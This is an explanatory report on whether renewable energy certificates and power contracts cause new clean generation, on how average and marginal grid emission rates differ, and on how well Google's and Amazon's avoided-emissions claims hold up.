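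Gillenwater, Lu and Fischlein (2014), in *Additionality of wind energy investments in the U.S. voluntary green power market*, tested the effect of certificate income on 248 wind farms registered with the Green-e certification programme. They estimated each farm's output from weather data and its costs and revenues over 25 years, including a federal tax credit of $21 per MWh for the first ten. Then they added certificate income of $2.10 per MWh, or $6.70 in the western states, and counted how many unprofitable farms became profitable.

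If investors could rely on those prices for all 25 years, a few farms became worth building. But sellers could rarely get a contract longer than three years, and investors said they typically counted unsold certificates as worth nothing. When Gillenwater and colleagues counted only three years of income, the effect was too small to see on their charts. By a rough calculation at an 8% discount rate, $2.10 per MWh for three years is worth only about 50 cents per MWh when spread over the farm's life, while the tax credit is worth about $13.

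Some farms in the sample had been built even though they looked unprofitable with certificate income included. Either the model overstated their costs or they had another source of money. Gillenwater and colleagues favour the second explanation because nearly all the farms could also sell certificates to utilities with legal quotas, in seven states on average, and utilities do sign long contracts. They concluded that wind developers used voluntary buyers as a fallback for certificates they could not sell elsewhere.

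Gillenwater's *Probabilistic decision model of wind power investment* (2013) reached a similar result by a different method, simulating an investor's decision many times with inputs from industry interviews. Both studies model decisions made when certificates were cheap. The 2014 paper says its conclusions would change if certificate prices, and investors' confidence in them, rose significantly.

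*Creative accounting* (Brander, Gillenwater and Ascui, 2018) describes the surplus with a supply curve that is flat up to the number of certificates existing plants can issue, then rises steeply. On the flat part, an extra buyer gets a certificate from a plant that was running anyway, at a price that covers little more than the cost of the transaction. Only buyers beyond the flat part pay for new plants, and subsidies keep extending the flat part by adding supply.

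They used data on 2,000 of the world's largest listed companies to estimate how much demand would have to grow before it affected supply. Ninety-seven of the companies were using the market-based method to lower their reported emissions, by 22.2 Mt in total. At 0.4 tonnes per MWh, that is about 55 TWh, or 1% of the world's renewable generation in 2015, so they concluded that demand would have to grow a hundredfold.

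That estimate is now far too high for the largest markets. NREL estimates that voluntary buyers already take nearly half of America's non-hydro renewable generation, and state quotas take much of the rest. Demand there could not even triple without exhausting the certificates from existing wind and solar plants. The price rise of 2021 and 2022 is also hard to explain if prices reflect only transaction costs. A surplus still seems likely because certificates remain cheap, but it is smaller than the 2018 paper estimated and may not cover every region and year.

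If the premises do hold, the effect on company reports is large. In 2022 Anders Bjørn and other researchers examined 115 companies with climate targets certified by the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks such targets against the goals of the Paris Agreement. Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions* says the data ran from 2015 to 2019. The companies reported a 31% cut in emissions from purchased energy. About two-thirds of that cut came from certificates, and the researchers put the real cut closer to 10%, according to Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions drops*. The researchers also calculated that 42% of the Scope 2 cuts the companies had pledged would not be real unless the accounting changed, as Bloomberg's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits* reports.

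This study assumes, based on earlier research, that certificates do not work and calculates the consequences, though people often cite it as evidence that they don't. If a fifth of certificate purchases had led to new generation, the real cut would have been about 14%. *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (Bjørn, Lund and Brander, 2025) applies stricter rules to 206 companies. The rules limit how far away or how old a plant can be, or require the company to have a PPA with it. These rules are also proxies for additionality, so the paper measures how much companies depend on the most questionable purchases.

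Bloomberg's 2024 analysis found that unbundled certificates made up 52% of Amazon's renewable energy in 2022 and 51% of Microsoft's. Google had already phased them out, and Michael Terrell, its senior director of energy and climate, said studies had raised "legitimate questions" about whether the certificates displaced fossil power.

The same objection does not apply to every certificate sold on its own. Brander gives the example of a trader who signs a long PPA with a new wind farm, takes on the risk, and plans to recover the money by selling certificates one at a time. Buyers of those certificates help pay for the farm. But the certificates look the same as any others, so a buyer would have to ask the trader for evidence.

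### Why long contracts have a better case

In a long PPA, the buyer promises a fixed price before the project is built, which helps the developer borrow. That matters because wind and solar farms cost a lot to build and little to run. *Corporate Power Purchase Agreements and Renewable Energy Growth* (Backstrom, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that financing accounts for 12% to 37% of the cost of a German solar project.

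More than 90% of the renewable capacity that opened in the US in 2023, excluding plants on customers' own sites, had some kind of long-term contract. O'Shaughnessy puts the share backed by voluntary buyers at about 34%. He also finds that voluntary buyers offer better terms, with fixed prices in 73% of their physical PPAs, compared with 56% of those signed by utilities and other electricity suppliers. This is good evidence that developers need contracts, but it doesn't show how many of the plants backed by voluntary buyers would have found a different buyer.

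Backstrom and colleagues used data on 2,313 American counties from 1990 to 2021 to test whether counties where companies had signed PPAs gained more renewable capacity. They controlled for lasting differences between counties, nationwide changes from year to year, state quotas, income, population and gas prices.

| PPAs signed by buyers other than utilities | Renewable capacity that goes with 1 MW of PPAs | Statistically distinguishable from 1? |
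|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar together | 1.57 MW | Yes |
| Solar only | 1.58 MW | Yes |
| Wind only | 1.10 MW | No |

The benchmark is 1 because the contracted plant counts toward the county's capacity. A new 100 MW wind farm with a PPA adds 100 MW whether or not the contract mattered, so the wind result is almost no help in determining whether contracts cause plants to be built. For solar, the extra 0.58 MW means counties with PPAs also gained other solar plants. The contracts may have helped those plants get built, for instance by paying for a power line that later projects could share, or by giving local developers a chance to learn how to get permits.

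Developers also look for the same sunny, cheap, well-connected places whether or not they have a corporate buyer, which would produce a similar pattern without a buyer's help. The solar figure was 1.60 in the sunnier half of counties and 1.23 in the other half, where it was not reliably different from 1, and this fits either explanation. Backstrom and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see projects that failed to get funding, which would show whether a contract was decisive. The study also compares counties with one another, so it would miss a solar farm in one county that replaced one in another.

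### Objections to long contracts

The most common objection is that other buyers were waiting, as with the solar farm that had two bidders. O'Shaughnessy answers that utilities probably could not have replaced voluntary demand at the same speed and scale. The purchase is also additional if the losing bidder, the retailer, goes on to sign with a different developer who has no other buyer. The country then gets two farms, although the company has no contract with the extra one. If no other farm is ready to build, the purchase has only changed who gets the power.

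The answer therefore depends on whether buyers or projects are in short supply, and grid connections can limit the supply of projects. Suppose developers in a region have 3,000 megawatts of projects ready, but the grid operator can connect only 1,000 a year. Another 100-megawatt contract adds 100 megawatts if buyers are otherwise offering contracts for 800 megawatts a year, but adds nothing if they are already offering contracts for 1,500, unless the new buyer also pays for grid upgrades or picks a site with spare grid capacity.

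Google partly blames these same connection delays for its rising emissions. If connections limit new projects where Google buys power, then some of its contracts are moving projects up the queue at other projects' expense. Its contracts may be in places with room to build and its data centres in places without, but Google would need to show this region by region.

In a state with a renewable power quota for utilities, a company's PPA comes on top of the quota only if the company retires the wind or solar farm's own certificates. If it swaps them for cheaper ones from another state, a utility can buy the originals and count the farm towards its quota. The state then ends up with no more renewable power than the law required, provided the quota was what determined how much was built there.

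Companies mostly buy where this risk is low. O'Shaughnessy finds that 72% of the renewable energy sold to voluntary buyers in 2023 came from states without binding quotas, and more than half came from Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas. But those three states are also among the cheapest places to generate wind power, so wind farms there are most likely to pay for themselves. A 2025 law phases out the federal tax credits for new wind and solar projects, so private contracts should matter more to later projects.

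A solar farm that nobody else would have built can still displace other projects by lowering the market price of power. Its midday output lowers the midday price, and another developer who planned to sell at that price may cancel a project. If 100 megawatts under contract discourage 60 megawatts elsewhere, the net addition is 40 megawatts. This displacement is easy to overlook because the canceled project never appears in anyone's records. Computer models of whole grids try to estimate it, but their results depend on how many plants they assume would be built without corporate buyers.

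O'Shaughnessy thinks such models overestimate how many plants would be built without corporate purchases. He points out that few American plants open without a long contract, and that planned plants still face local opposition, permit problems and volatile financing. That is a fair criticism of a model that treats every profitable project as certain to be built. But a long contract with a utility would also finance a plant, so the high share of plants with contracts doesn't show how many would exist without corporate contracts.

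The case for PPAs was also stronger in the past. Wilson Ricks, a Princeton researcher who criticizes simple annual matching, told Latitude Media that early corporate purchases helped bring down the cost of renewables. By his account, that is one reason the same kind of contract achieves less today, since cheap wind and solar need less support.

### Many buyers together

Defenders of voluntary buying often say that looking for the effect of a single purchase is a mistake. WRI, one of the two organisations behind the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, wrote in *Scope 2* that the "market effect is cumulative". Similarly, a bakery bakes more when more people buy bread, even though no shopper can point to the loaf that was baked because of them.

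The logic holds where supply responds to demand. Suppose developers build one 100,000 MWh plant for every 100,000 MWh of extra demand, and a company buys 100 MWh. Its purchase will almost certainly change nothing, but it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of triggering a new plant that supplies 100,000 MWh. The expected effect is therefore 100 MWh, the same amount the company bought.

If existing plants hold millions of unsold certificates, however, no plausible purchase would cause a new plant to be built, and even a thousand such purchases would have no effect until they used up the surplus. The Carbon Offset Guide's *Green Power Purchasing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* makes this argument against the expectation that growing demand will eventually lead to new plants. Öko-Institut's *Electricity Disclosure and Carbon Footprinting* uses the term "additionality by overshooting demand" for the point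 at which growing demand would do so.

To quantify the combined effect, O'Shaughnessy estimates that certificates raised the revenue of the plants that sold them by 8% to 14% between 2014 and 2023, and assumes that each 1% rise in revenue leads developers to supply 2% to 3% more. On these figures, certificates account for about 17% to 43% of the renewable energy built outside state quotas, or 7% to 18% of all renewable energy built. His upper estimate assumes that everything sold under voluntary long-term contracts depended on those buyers, which raises the share of the total to 25%. The full range is 260 million to 940 million MWh of additional renewable energy over the decade.

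Brander (2025) reviewed the calculation two months later and found its key number, how much supply responds to revenue, poorly supported. The number comes from a 2011 working paper on certificates that utilities must buy by law, and investors trust that income more than income from voluntary sales. Queues for grid connections have also grown since then, which makes it harder for developers to respond to any price. He also objects that the method assumes extra revenue must produce new plants, which is what it was supposed to test.

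O'Shaughnessy says voluntary buyers "drove" this generation, but he does not present the result as additionality and accepts that something else might have driven some of it without them. He argues that even payments to plants that were already profitable make developers stronger, because developers' margins are thin. Brander doubts that a profit-seeking company would use the extra money to build unprofitable plants.

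Even if the numbers are right, they do not support companies' claims. Voluntary buyers bought about 1.7 billion MWh over the decade. Dividing O'Shaughnessy's range by that total gives 0.15 to 0.55 MWh of generation for each MWh bought. A company that matched all its electricity would therefore, on average, have caused clean generation equal to 15% to 55% of its use, before subtracting what other buyers would have done in its place. The figure would be higher for buyers with long contracts and lower for those with spot certificates.

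### Old reactors, old dams and plants that do not exist yet

Additionality is simplest to judge for solar and wind farms. AI companies now also buy power from plants that have run for decades and from plants that nobody has yet shown how to build, and the usual tests produce odd results for both.

Amazon has contracted with Talen Energy for 1,900 megawatts from Susquehanna, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that has operated since the 1980s. At 90% of capacity, that share of the plant would generate 15 TWh a year, perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the electricity Amazon uses. If the plant would have run until 2042 anyway, none of this electricity is additional, and Amazon has taken clean power that other customers on the same grid would have used.

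The contract might still have some effect. Several American reactors closed in the 2010s because they lost money, and a federal tax credit that now protects reactors against low power prices ends after 2032. Suppose Susquehanna would have a 10% chance of closing at that point without the contract. The contract would then preserve an expected one year of output out of the 17 from 2026 to 2042, or about 6%. To claim more, a buyer would have to show that the plant was in real danger of closing, or that the contract paid for equipment that raised its output.

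Microsoft has a much better case with the Crane Clean Energy Center, the 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island that closed in 2019 for economic reasons. Its owner, Constellation, announced the expensive restart in 2024 together with a 20-year contract to sell the power to Microsoft. A rule that counted only new plants would exclude the reactor, although it could add about 6.6 TWh a year to the grid, equal to 18% of Microsoft's electricity use in fiscal 2025.

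It is unclear whether another buyer would have signed if Microsoft had not. The owner of Palisades, a closed nuclear plant in Michigan, arranged a restart with a federal loan and contracts with rural electricity cooperatives, so a restart does not need a technology company. With demand for nuclear power rising, Crane's owner might have found another buyer a few years later. Microsoft's purchase would then be additional only for those years, as with the wind farm that opened three years early.

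The Hawks Nest hydroelectric plant in West Virginia is nearly a century old, and its owner is modernising it. For a plant like this, additionality has to be judged separately for the output the old equipment would have produced anyway and the output the upgrade adds. Suppose an old dam generates 500,000 MWh a year, and new turbines raise this to 550,000 MWh. If the buyer's contract paid for the turbines, the extra 50,000 MWh is additional. The other 500,000 MWh is not additional for as long as the old machinery would have lasted. If it would have failed in ten years and nobody else would have replaced it, the whole output becomes additional from that year.

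Some respondents to the GHG Protocol's consultation proposed a test that would cover such cases by counting any measurable change at a plant, such as an upgrade. However, the test would not require the buyer to have caused the change. It would correctly identify the 50,000 MWh but credit it to any buyer, including one who signed after the owner had ordered the turbines.

The case for additionality is strongest for early contracts for new technology, because few other customers will pay above the market price for power from an unproven machine. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy power from a fusion plant that the start-up Helion plans to build, and in 2024 Google agreed to buy power from small reactors designed by Kairos Power. Google has also backed a new kind of geothermal plant. But the output from such contracts is the least certain. A 50-megawatt plant with a one-in-five chance of working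 has the same expected output as a 10-megawatt plant that is certain to work.

The buyer's risk also matters. A company that promises to pay for power on delivery pays nothing if the plant never runs, and the promise alone doesn't fund the research. It may help the developer raise money from others, but an advance payment or a share of the construction risk would help more. If the first plants work and later ones become cheaper, the benefit could far exceed that of the power in the contract, as happened with early solar purchases. Certificates would not record this wider benefit.

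Some contracted projects fall through, and the rest add no clean power until they open, which may be after the data centres they are meant to match have started running. Amazon told Bloomberg in 2024 that its projects could take several years to come online, and that it sometimes used unbundled certificates "to temporarily bridge the gap". During those years, part of the company's matching comes from certificates with a poor claim to be additional, even though the contracts behind its headline capacity have a good one.

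## Average and marginal emissions: what changes when a data centre or a solar farm is added

A new solar farm cuts emissions only if fossil plants run less because of it, and the size of the cut depends on which plants those are. Likewise, the emissions a new data centre adds depend on which plants run more to supply it. The location-based method cannot measure either effect, because it uses the grid's average emission rate, and the plants that respond to a change are rarely representative of the whole grid.

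### One hour on a small grid

A grid operator generally meets demand with the cheapest available plants first, a ranking called the dispatch order. Wind and solar farms burn no fuel, so they run whenever the weather allows, and nuclear plants cost little to keep running. Gas and coal plants follow, in an order that depends on fuel prices. When demand changes, the operator turns up or down the last plant running in the dispatch order, which engineers call the marginal plant.

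Suppose a grid supplies 1,000 MW for one hour, with 600 MW from zero-carbon plants and 400 MW from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes per MWh. The gas plants emit 160 tonnes, so the grid's average rate is 0.16 tonnes per MWh. Then a 100 MW data centre opens. The zero-carbon plants are already producing all they can, so the gas plants increase their output to 500 MW and emit 200 tonnes. The data centre adds 40 tonnes for 100 MWh, a marginal rate of 0.4 tonnes per MWh.

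The new average rate is 200 ÷ 1,100 = 0.18, so the location-based method assigns the data centre 18 tonnes. It assigns the other 22 tonnes to everyone else on the grid, whose total rises from 160 to 182 tonnes although they have changed nothing.

If a solar farm producing 100 MW had opened instead, the gas plants would have dropped to 300 MW, saving 40 tonnes. Multiplying the solar farm's output by the original average rate would give 16 tonnes. The average rate therefore understates both the emissions the data centre adds and the emissions the solar farm avoids.

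The marginal rate also changes through the day. Suppose the gas plants can produce at most 500 MW, and beyond that the operator has to use coal plants that emit 1 tonne per MWh:

| Hour | Demand before the data centre | Plants running | Emissions the data centre adds | Emissions the new average assigns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny midday | 500 MW | 500 MW clean, with another 100 MW going to waste | 0 t | 0 t |
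| Evening | 1,000 MW | 600 MW clean, 400 MW gas | 40 t | 18 t |
| Evening peak | 1,200 MW | 600 MW clean, 500 MW gas, 100 MW coal | 100 t | 31 t |

Over the three hours, the data centre adds 140 tonnes of emissions, but the average method assigns it 49. A second solar farm that generates only at midday would not cut emissions, because the grid is already wasting clean power then.

The marginal plant is harder to identify on real grids. When a power line is full, each side of it has a different marginal plant. Stored energy can also shift emissions to a later hour. If a dam releases extra water to serve a data centre at noon, it has less for the evening, when a gas plant may have to make up the difference. The data centre would then have caused gas to be burned, even though the dam emits nothing.

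### Estimating the response of existing plants

Nobody can run the same hour twice, with and without the data centre. Researchers instead compare many past hours, using a regression of this general form:

emissions = marginal rate × demand + effects of season, time of day and other factors

If emissions are 55 tonnes higher in hours when demand is 100 MWh higher, other things being equal, the estimated marginal rate is 0.55 tonnes per MWh. *Marginal Emissions Factors for the US Electricity System* (2012) gave the first systematic estimates for the US, based on hourly generation and emissions from 2006 to 2011. *Spatial and Temporal Heterogeneity of Marginal Emissions* (Graff Zivin, Kotchen and Mansur, 2012) accounted for electricity trade within interconnected markets. It used data from 2007 to 2009 and found marginal rates more than three times as high in some places as in others.

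Differences in fuel explain much of that variation. *Quantifying effects of solar power adoption on CO2 emissions reduction* (2025) describes a New England grid that depends on gas and nuclear power, and central and Midwestern grids that rely more on coal. The same solar panels could therefore displace mostly gas in one region and more coal in another.

Holland, Kotchen and colleagues (2022) estimated marginal emission rates by region, hour and year in *Why marginal CO2 emissions are not decreasing for US electricity*. They put the national marginal rate for 2019 at 0.591 tonnes per MWh, compared with an average rate of about 0.4. The average rate had fallen during the 2010s, but the marginal rate had not. Andrew Yates, one of the researchers, told the trade publication Utility Dive that extra demand caused slightly more emissions in 2019 than in 2010 because coal plants, rather than gas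 plants, met that demand in more hours.

The average emissions rate can fall while the marginal rate rises. This can happen when gas becomes cheap on a grid where coal plants run day and night and gas plants follow the ups and downs of demand. Gas plants then run day and night, some coal plants close, and the remaining ones follow demand. The average rate falls because the grid burns less coal, but the marginal rate rises because coal now meets the next megawatt-hour of demand. Coal plants also burn more fuel per megawatt-hour when they run well below full output. A company that used average rates would have reported falling emissions from each new megawatt-hour of demand over a decade when the short-run effect was flat or slightly rising.

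Regression uses data on how real plants behaved, but it usually produces one rate for a range of conditions. On the small grid above, the true rate was 0, 0.4 or 1 depending on the hour, and a straight line fitted to all the hours would give a rate that matches none of them. Estimates from past years also go out of date as the grid changes.

Wind and solar may save less CO2 than a simple calculation implies, because fossil plants become less efficient when operators turn them down. *Assessing the real implications for CO2 as generation from renewables increases* (2025) examines this effect in California and Texas. If the gas and coal plants there had run far from their best operating range, their emissions would have been 12% to 26% higher than they were. The plants seldom ran that way, so the real loss was smaller. This is a reason to lower estimates of avoided emissions slightly, but not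 to reject them.

A dispatch model instead lists every plant with its costs and limits, then calculates the cheapest way to meet demand, once with the data centre and once without. Dividing the difference in emissions by the added megawatt-hours gives the marginal rate. The model can also simulate a grid with a different mix of plants from today's, but the modeller has to supply fuel prices, outages and bids, which plant owners may keep confidential.

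Market prices give another clue to which plant is marginal, though the same price can fit plants with very different emissions. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units and an efficient plant uses 7.5 million per MWh, its fuel costs $30 per MWh and it emits about 0.4 tonnes of CO2. A wholesale price near $30 suggests that such a plant is marginal, but a coal plant might also cost $30 to run, and a dam's owner may ask $30 because they could sell the power for that much later. A price below zero often means the grid is wasting wind or solar power.

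### Plants that open because demand grew

These methods usually hold the set of power plants fixed, so they estimate a short-run marginal rate. A data centre that runs for decades changes that set, because utilities build plants to serve it, higher prices attract developers, and owners of old plants may put off closing them.

Guidelines published under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol in 2007, for measuring the effect of projects connected to a grid, deal with this through a combined margin:

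combined margin = (1 − w) × operating margin + w × build margin

The operating margin is the emission rate of the existing plants that run more or less because of the change. The build margin is the emission rate of the plants whose construction the change causes or prevents. The weight w ranges from 0, for a change that affects only existing plants, to 1, for one that affects only construction.

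On the small grid in the evening, the operating margin is 0.4. Suppose the data centre leads to new plants that generate 70% of their output from wind and solar and 30% from gas. The build margin is then 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. With w at 0.5, the combined margin is 0.26, and the data centre is responsible for 26 tonnes an hour. That figure would be 34 tonnes with w at 0.2 and 18 with w at 0.8, so the choice of weight has a large effect on the answer.

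A capacity-expansion model replaces that choice with a simulation. It finds the cheapest combination of plants to build, run and close over several decades, given laws and fuel prices. Comparing runs with and without the added demand gives a long-run marginal emissions rate, which includes the effects of changes in both construction and operation.

Gagnon, Bistline and colleagues (2022), in *Short-run marginal emission rates omit important impacts of electric-sector interventions*, used such rates to challenge Holland's application of the 2019 figure to future electric cars. Holland and colleagues had applied it to the Biden administration's vehicle targets through 2030. Gagnon and colleagues estimated the effect of the same cars with long-run rates from Cambium, a dataset published by NREL:

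| Type of rate | When the cars charge | Tonnes per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run (Holland and colleagues) | In proportion to existing demand | 0.591 to 0.631 |
| Long-run | In proportion to existing demand | 0.286 to 0.336 |
| Long-run | 90% between 8am and 4pm | 0.200 to 0.286 |

The ranges for the long-run rates cover three possible futures. The rates are lower because, under the policies and prices of the time, growing demand would have led developers to build a good deal of wind and solar. State laws also lowered the rates, since thirty-one states and Washington, DC required part of their electricity to come from clean sources. If the required share is 40% and the requirement is binding, utilities that sell another 100 MWh must obtain another 40 MWh of clean power.

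*Planning for the evolution of the electric grid* (Gagnon and Cole, 2022) found a negative long-run rate for one pattern of added afternoon demand. Afternoon demand can raise the price solar farms receive, so developers build more of them. Those farms also generate when the new customer is using little power, and that output can displace enough fossil power to outweigh the emissions from serving the customer.

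Gagnon and Cole compared emission rates by adding 31 patterns of demand to a model of the American grid. They calculated how much emissions changed in the full model, then tested how closely each type of rate reproduced that change. The long-run rate came closest. The short-run rate gave much higher emissions, and the average rate was sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

They also found that adding up short-run rates over a project's life may not give its total effect, even if each year's rate is correct. Suppose gas is the marginal plant in every hour of the next 20 years, with or without a data centre, so every short-run rate is 0.4. If the utility also builds a wind farm because of the data centre, the data centre adds less to emissions than those rates imply, but the rates stay at 0.4 because gas is still marginal in every hour.

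*Economy-wide evaluation of CO2 and air quality impacts of electrification* (2022) similarly compares a full energy model with simplified calculations that use emission factors, for electric cars, heating and other uses. In the full model, electrification cuts emissions even without a national climate policy. Earlier studies based on short-run marginal emission rates had often found smaller benefits.

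Both comparisons use a model's output as the correct answer. They are good evidence that a long-run rate matches the model's results better than a short-run or average rate does. They are much weaker evidence of whether the model correctly predicts what people will build, which also depends on tax credits, permits and grid connections.

EPRI used its own long-run model to study data centres. It found that in the near term, each added megawatt-hour of data centre demand would cause more emissions than the current grid average, because existing coal and gas plants would run more. By 2035, as developers built cleaner plants, the marginal rate would be 61% to 84% below the current average, or about 0.06 to 0.14 tonnes per MWh compared with a national average of roughly 0.37.

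The study dates from 2024, and the estimates by Gagnon and colleagues are older. Both predate the 2025 law that phases out tax credits for new wind and solar, and that law weakens one of the reasons to expect such a steep fall. Long-run rates are probably higher now than the figures in either source, though how much higher depends on what developers build without the credits.

### Which rate fits a data centre

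A short-run rate suits a decision that lasts a few hours, such as moving a batch of computing from evening to noon. A data centre that will run for 20 years needs a long-run rate, adjusted for the years before new plants open. NREL began a project with Amazon in 2023 to write a guide for such calculations, and described data centre investments as "somewhere between medium and long term".

How soon new plants arrive can greatly change the estimate. A data centre drawing a steady 100 MW uses 17.5 million MWh over 20 years. That would cause 10.3 Mt of emissions at the short-run rate of 0.59 tonnes per MWh, or 5.3 Mt at a long-run rate of 0.3. If new plants took five years to arrive, the higher rate would apply for five years and the lower one for 15, for a total of 6.5 Mt. Both rates are American averages from studies of electric cars, so a real calculation would need rates that reflect the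 local grid and a data centre's steady demand.

The long-run rate can be higher than the short-run rate. If a utility builds a gas plant to supply a large campus, the data centre's marginal rate is close to that plant's rate, perhaps for its whole life. On a grid with plenty of surplus wind, the short-run rate could be much lower. A campus that needs a gigawatt is also too large for any rate calculated from small changes in demand. The utility would have to model the campus together with the plants and lines it plans to build.

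The same logic applies to clean power purchases, because a new plant can discourage other projects. In a model where growing demand leads mostly to new wind and solar, a solar farm added from outside the model displaces some of the wind and solar that would otherwise have been built. The farm therefore cuts emissions by much less per megawatt-hour in the long run than in the short run.

A company therefore has to use the same type of rate to estimate the emissions its clean power avoids and the emissions its demand causes. If it used the short-run rate of 0.59 tonnes per MWh for 100 MWh of solar power and a long-run rate of 0.3 for 100 MWh of data centre demand, it would show a net reduction of 29 tonnes, even though the two would cancel out on the same grid in the same hours. Mixing rates in this way could produce an apparent reduction for a buyer that uses emissions matching, which means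 buying clean power until its estimated savings equal the emissions from the buyer's demand.

### A rate that nobody can observe

The main objection to marginal rates is that they cannot be measured. An instrument in a gas plant's chimney records what the plant emitted, but not what it would have emitted if a nearby data centre had closed. Marginal rates therefore have to be estimated, and different methods give different results.

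In the dispute over electric cars, the short-run estimate of emissions is about twice the long-run estimate for the same demand. Most of that gap arises because the short-run estimate is based on existing plants and the long-run one on future construction. But long-run estimates also vary with the assumed future, and daytime charging lowers them further. A company that can choose the provider, method and year after seeing the results can easily pick a favourable number.

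Average rates are uncertain too, because they may include clean power that companies have already claimed through contracts. These contracts are often private, so the services that publish the rates may not know what to leave out. *Untangling Carbon-free Energy Attribution and Carbon Intensity Estimation for Carbon-aware Computing* (Maji, Bashir and colleagues, 2023) examined 123 regions and found that the resulting errors could reach 194%.

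That figure is a worst case, for a region where 66% of electricity is renewable and companies have claimed all of it. Everyone else's rate would then be 2.9 times the published average. A complete residual mix would fix this double counting, but no similar correction would make a marginal rate observable, so the comparison with average rates only partly answers the objection.

A stronger reply is that a rough estimate of marginal emissions can be more useful than a precise figure based on the average rate. In the evening hour on the small grid, the data centre added 40 tonnes. A marginal estimate that was wrong by up to 30% would fall between 28 and 52 tonnes, still closer than the 18 tonnes from the average rate. That may be accurate enough to tell whether a data centre's effect is large or small.

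Estimates of marginal emission rates are not accurate enough to support every claim. Suppose a company adds a data centre that uses 100 MWh where the marginal rate is 0.4 tonnes per MWh, and a solar farm that generates 100 MWh where the rate is 0.5. Its central estimate is a net saving of 10 tonnes. If each rate could be off by 30%, the data centre could have caused 28 to 52 tonnes of emissions and the solar farm could have saved 35 to 65. These ranges overlap, so the company could not say whether it had raised or lowered emissions. This uncertainty matters most for a buyer trying to show that its net effect is exactly zero.

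### Google's 58 million tonnes

Brandt writes that more efficient hardware and software, together with clean energy purchases, avoided over 58 Mt of emissions in 2025. Without them, she says, Google's "ambition-based" footprint would have been five times larger. These figures are consistent, since the footprint was about 14 Mt and adding 58 Mt gives 72 Mt. The claim depends on what Google assumes would have happened without these measures.

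Google compares its actual emissions with "a scenario where we didn't take action". According to Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* (2026), that scenario leaves out both the clean energy contracts and the hardware and software improvements made since 2018. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) counts actions taken "as part of normal operations" as well as those taken for the climate. A company that pays for its own electricity would have bought more efficient chips anyway to save money, so the emissions those chips avoid would not count under the definition of additionality used for clean power.

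Most of the 58 Mt probably comes from efficiency, judging by Google's electricity figures. The schedule reviewed by Ernst & Young shows that contracts and certificates lower Google's Scope 2 emissions by 12.3 Mt, which would leave 46 Mt for efficiency. An estimate based on marginal rates could attribute more to the purchases. If Google bought about as much clean power as the 43.6 TWh it used, and every megawatt-hour saved the 0.591 tonnes in Holland's estimate, the purchases would have avoided 26 Mt, leaving 32 Mt for efficiency.

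At the average emissions rate of the grids Google uses, 32 to 46 Mt corresponds to about 90 to 130 TWh of electricity, or two to three times its actual consumption. Some of the savings may come from making fewer servers, so the electricity figure could be smaller. The scenario seems to assume that Google would have done as much computing in 2025 with much less efficient machines. It would more likely have done less, because the extra electricity would have cost billions of dollars and the grids could not have supplied it quickly. Better chips are part of the reason AI use and Google's electricity demand could grow so fast.

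Estimates of the energy saved by efficiency can differ several-fold depending on the comparison chosen. Brandt reports that Google's data centres use 0.09 units of energy on cooling and other overhead for every unit used for computing, against an industry average of 0.54. Amazon compares its own data centres with a public cloud average of 0.25. If nearly all of Google's electricity went to such data centres, Google would have saved about 18 TWh against the first average but only 6.4 TWh against the second. At Google's average grid emissions rate, those savings equal 6.3 Mt and 2.2 Mt of avoided emissions.

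Another difficulty is that Google estimates the savings from each initiative and then combines them, so the total is sound only if Google corrects for overlap. Suppose new chips halve the energy each calculation needs and new software halves the number of calculations. A job that once used 100 MWh now uses 25, a saving of 75 MWh. Measuring each improvement separately against the original job would give two savings of 50 MWh, which add up to 100 MWh and imply that the job now uses no electricity.

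Neither Brandt's announcement nor the summary page of Google's report divides the 58 Mt among hardware, software and clean energy. An outsider would need that breakdown, the amount of computing Google assumed, and the emission rate for each place and year to recalculate the figure. Ernst & Young reviewed a schedule of emissions, energy and water metrics that does not include the 58 Mt, and the firm states that it expresses no conclusion on anything else in Google's environmental report. The figure therefore has weaker support than the emissions totals beside it.

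### Amazon's 48 million tonnes

Amazon says its 42 gigawatts of carbon-free projects will avoid 48 Mt of emissions "once fully operational". The figure covers only clean power, which makes it easier to examine than Google's. But it is for a future portfolio, so it would be wrong to subtract it from the emissions Amazon reported for 2025.

Amazon's wording leaves it unclear whether the 48 Mt is an annual figure, but the projects' expected output suggests that it is. Dividing 48 Mt by the expected 131 TWh a year gives 0.37 tonnes per MWh, a plausible rate for a large mix of grids. An earlier Amazon page gave an annual total of 27.8 million tons for a smaller portfolio.

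The endnote to the 48 Mt claim defines carbon-free energy and gives neither a baseline nor an emission rate. The implied rate of 0.37 is close to the US average, but it could also be a blend of marginal rates from several countries. For the total to be a true reduction, nearly all of the 131 TWh would have to be additional, unless the rate already allows for some displacement. A rough recalculation shows how much those assumptions matter:

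| Assumption | Emissions avoided per year |
|---|---|
| Amazon's total, which implies 0.37 tonnes per MWh | 48 Mt |
| Holland and colleagues' short-run rate for the US | 77 Mt |
| Gagnon and colleagues' long-run rates for the US | 37 to 44 Mt |
| Amazon's implied rate, if half the power would have existed anyway | 24 Mt |

The US rates are only a guide, because about two-fifths of the portfolio's capacity is in other countries. Judged by these rates alone, Amazon's figure looks moderate, well below the short-run estimate and slightly above the long-run ones. Additionality is a larger source of doubt. For example, if the total includes the contract with the existing Susquehanna nuclear plant, that contract would account for about 5.5 Mt of the 48 Mt at the implied rate.

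Location also makes a large difference, as Amazon has argued while campaigning for the Greenhouse Gas Protocol to include emissions-based accounting. Amazon's *How we count carbon emissions from electricity matters* gives rates of 0.64 tonnes per MWh in Indiana and 0.28 in California. On those figures, a solar farm in Indiana avoids more than twice as many emissions per megawatt-hour as one in California. Using one rate for the whole portfolio would hide this difference, which Amazon considers the most important.

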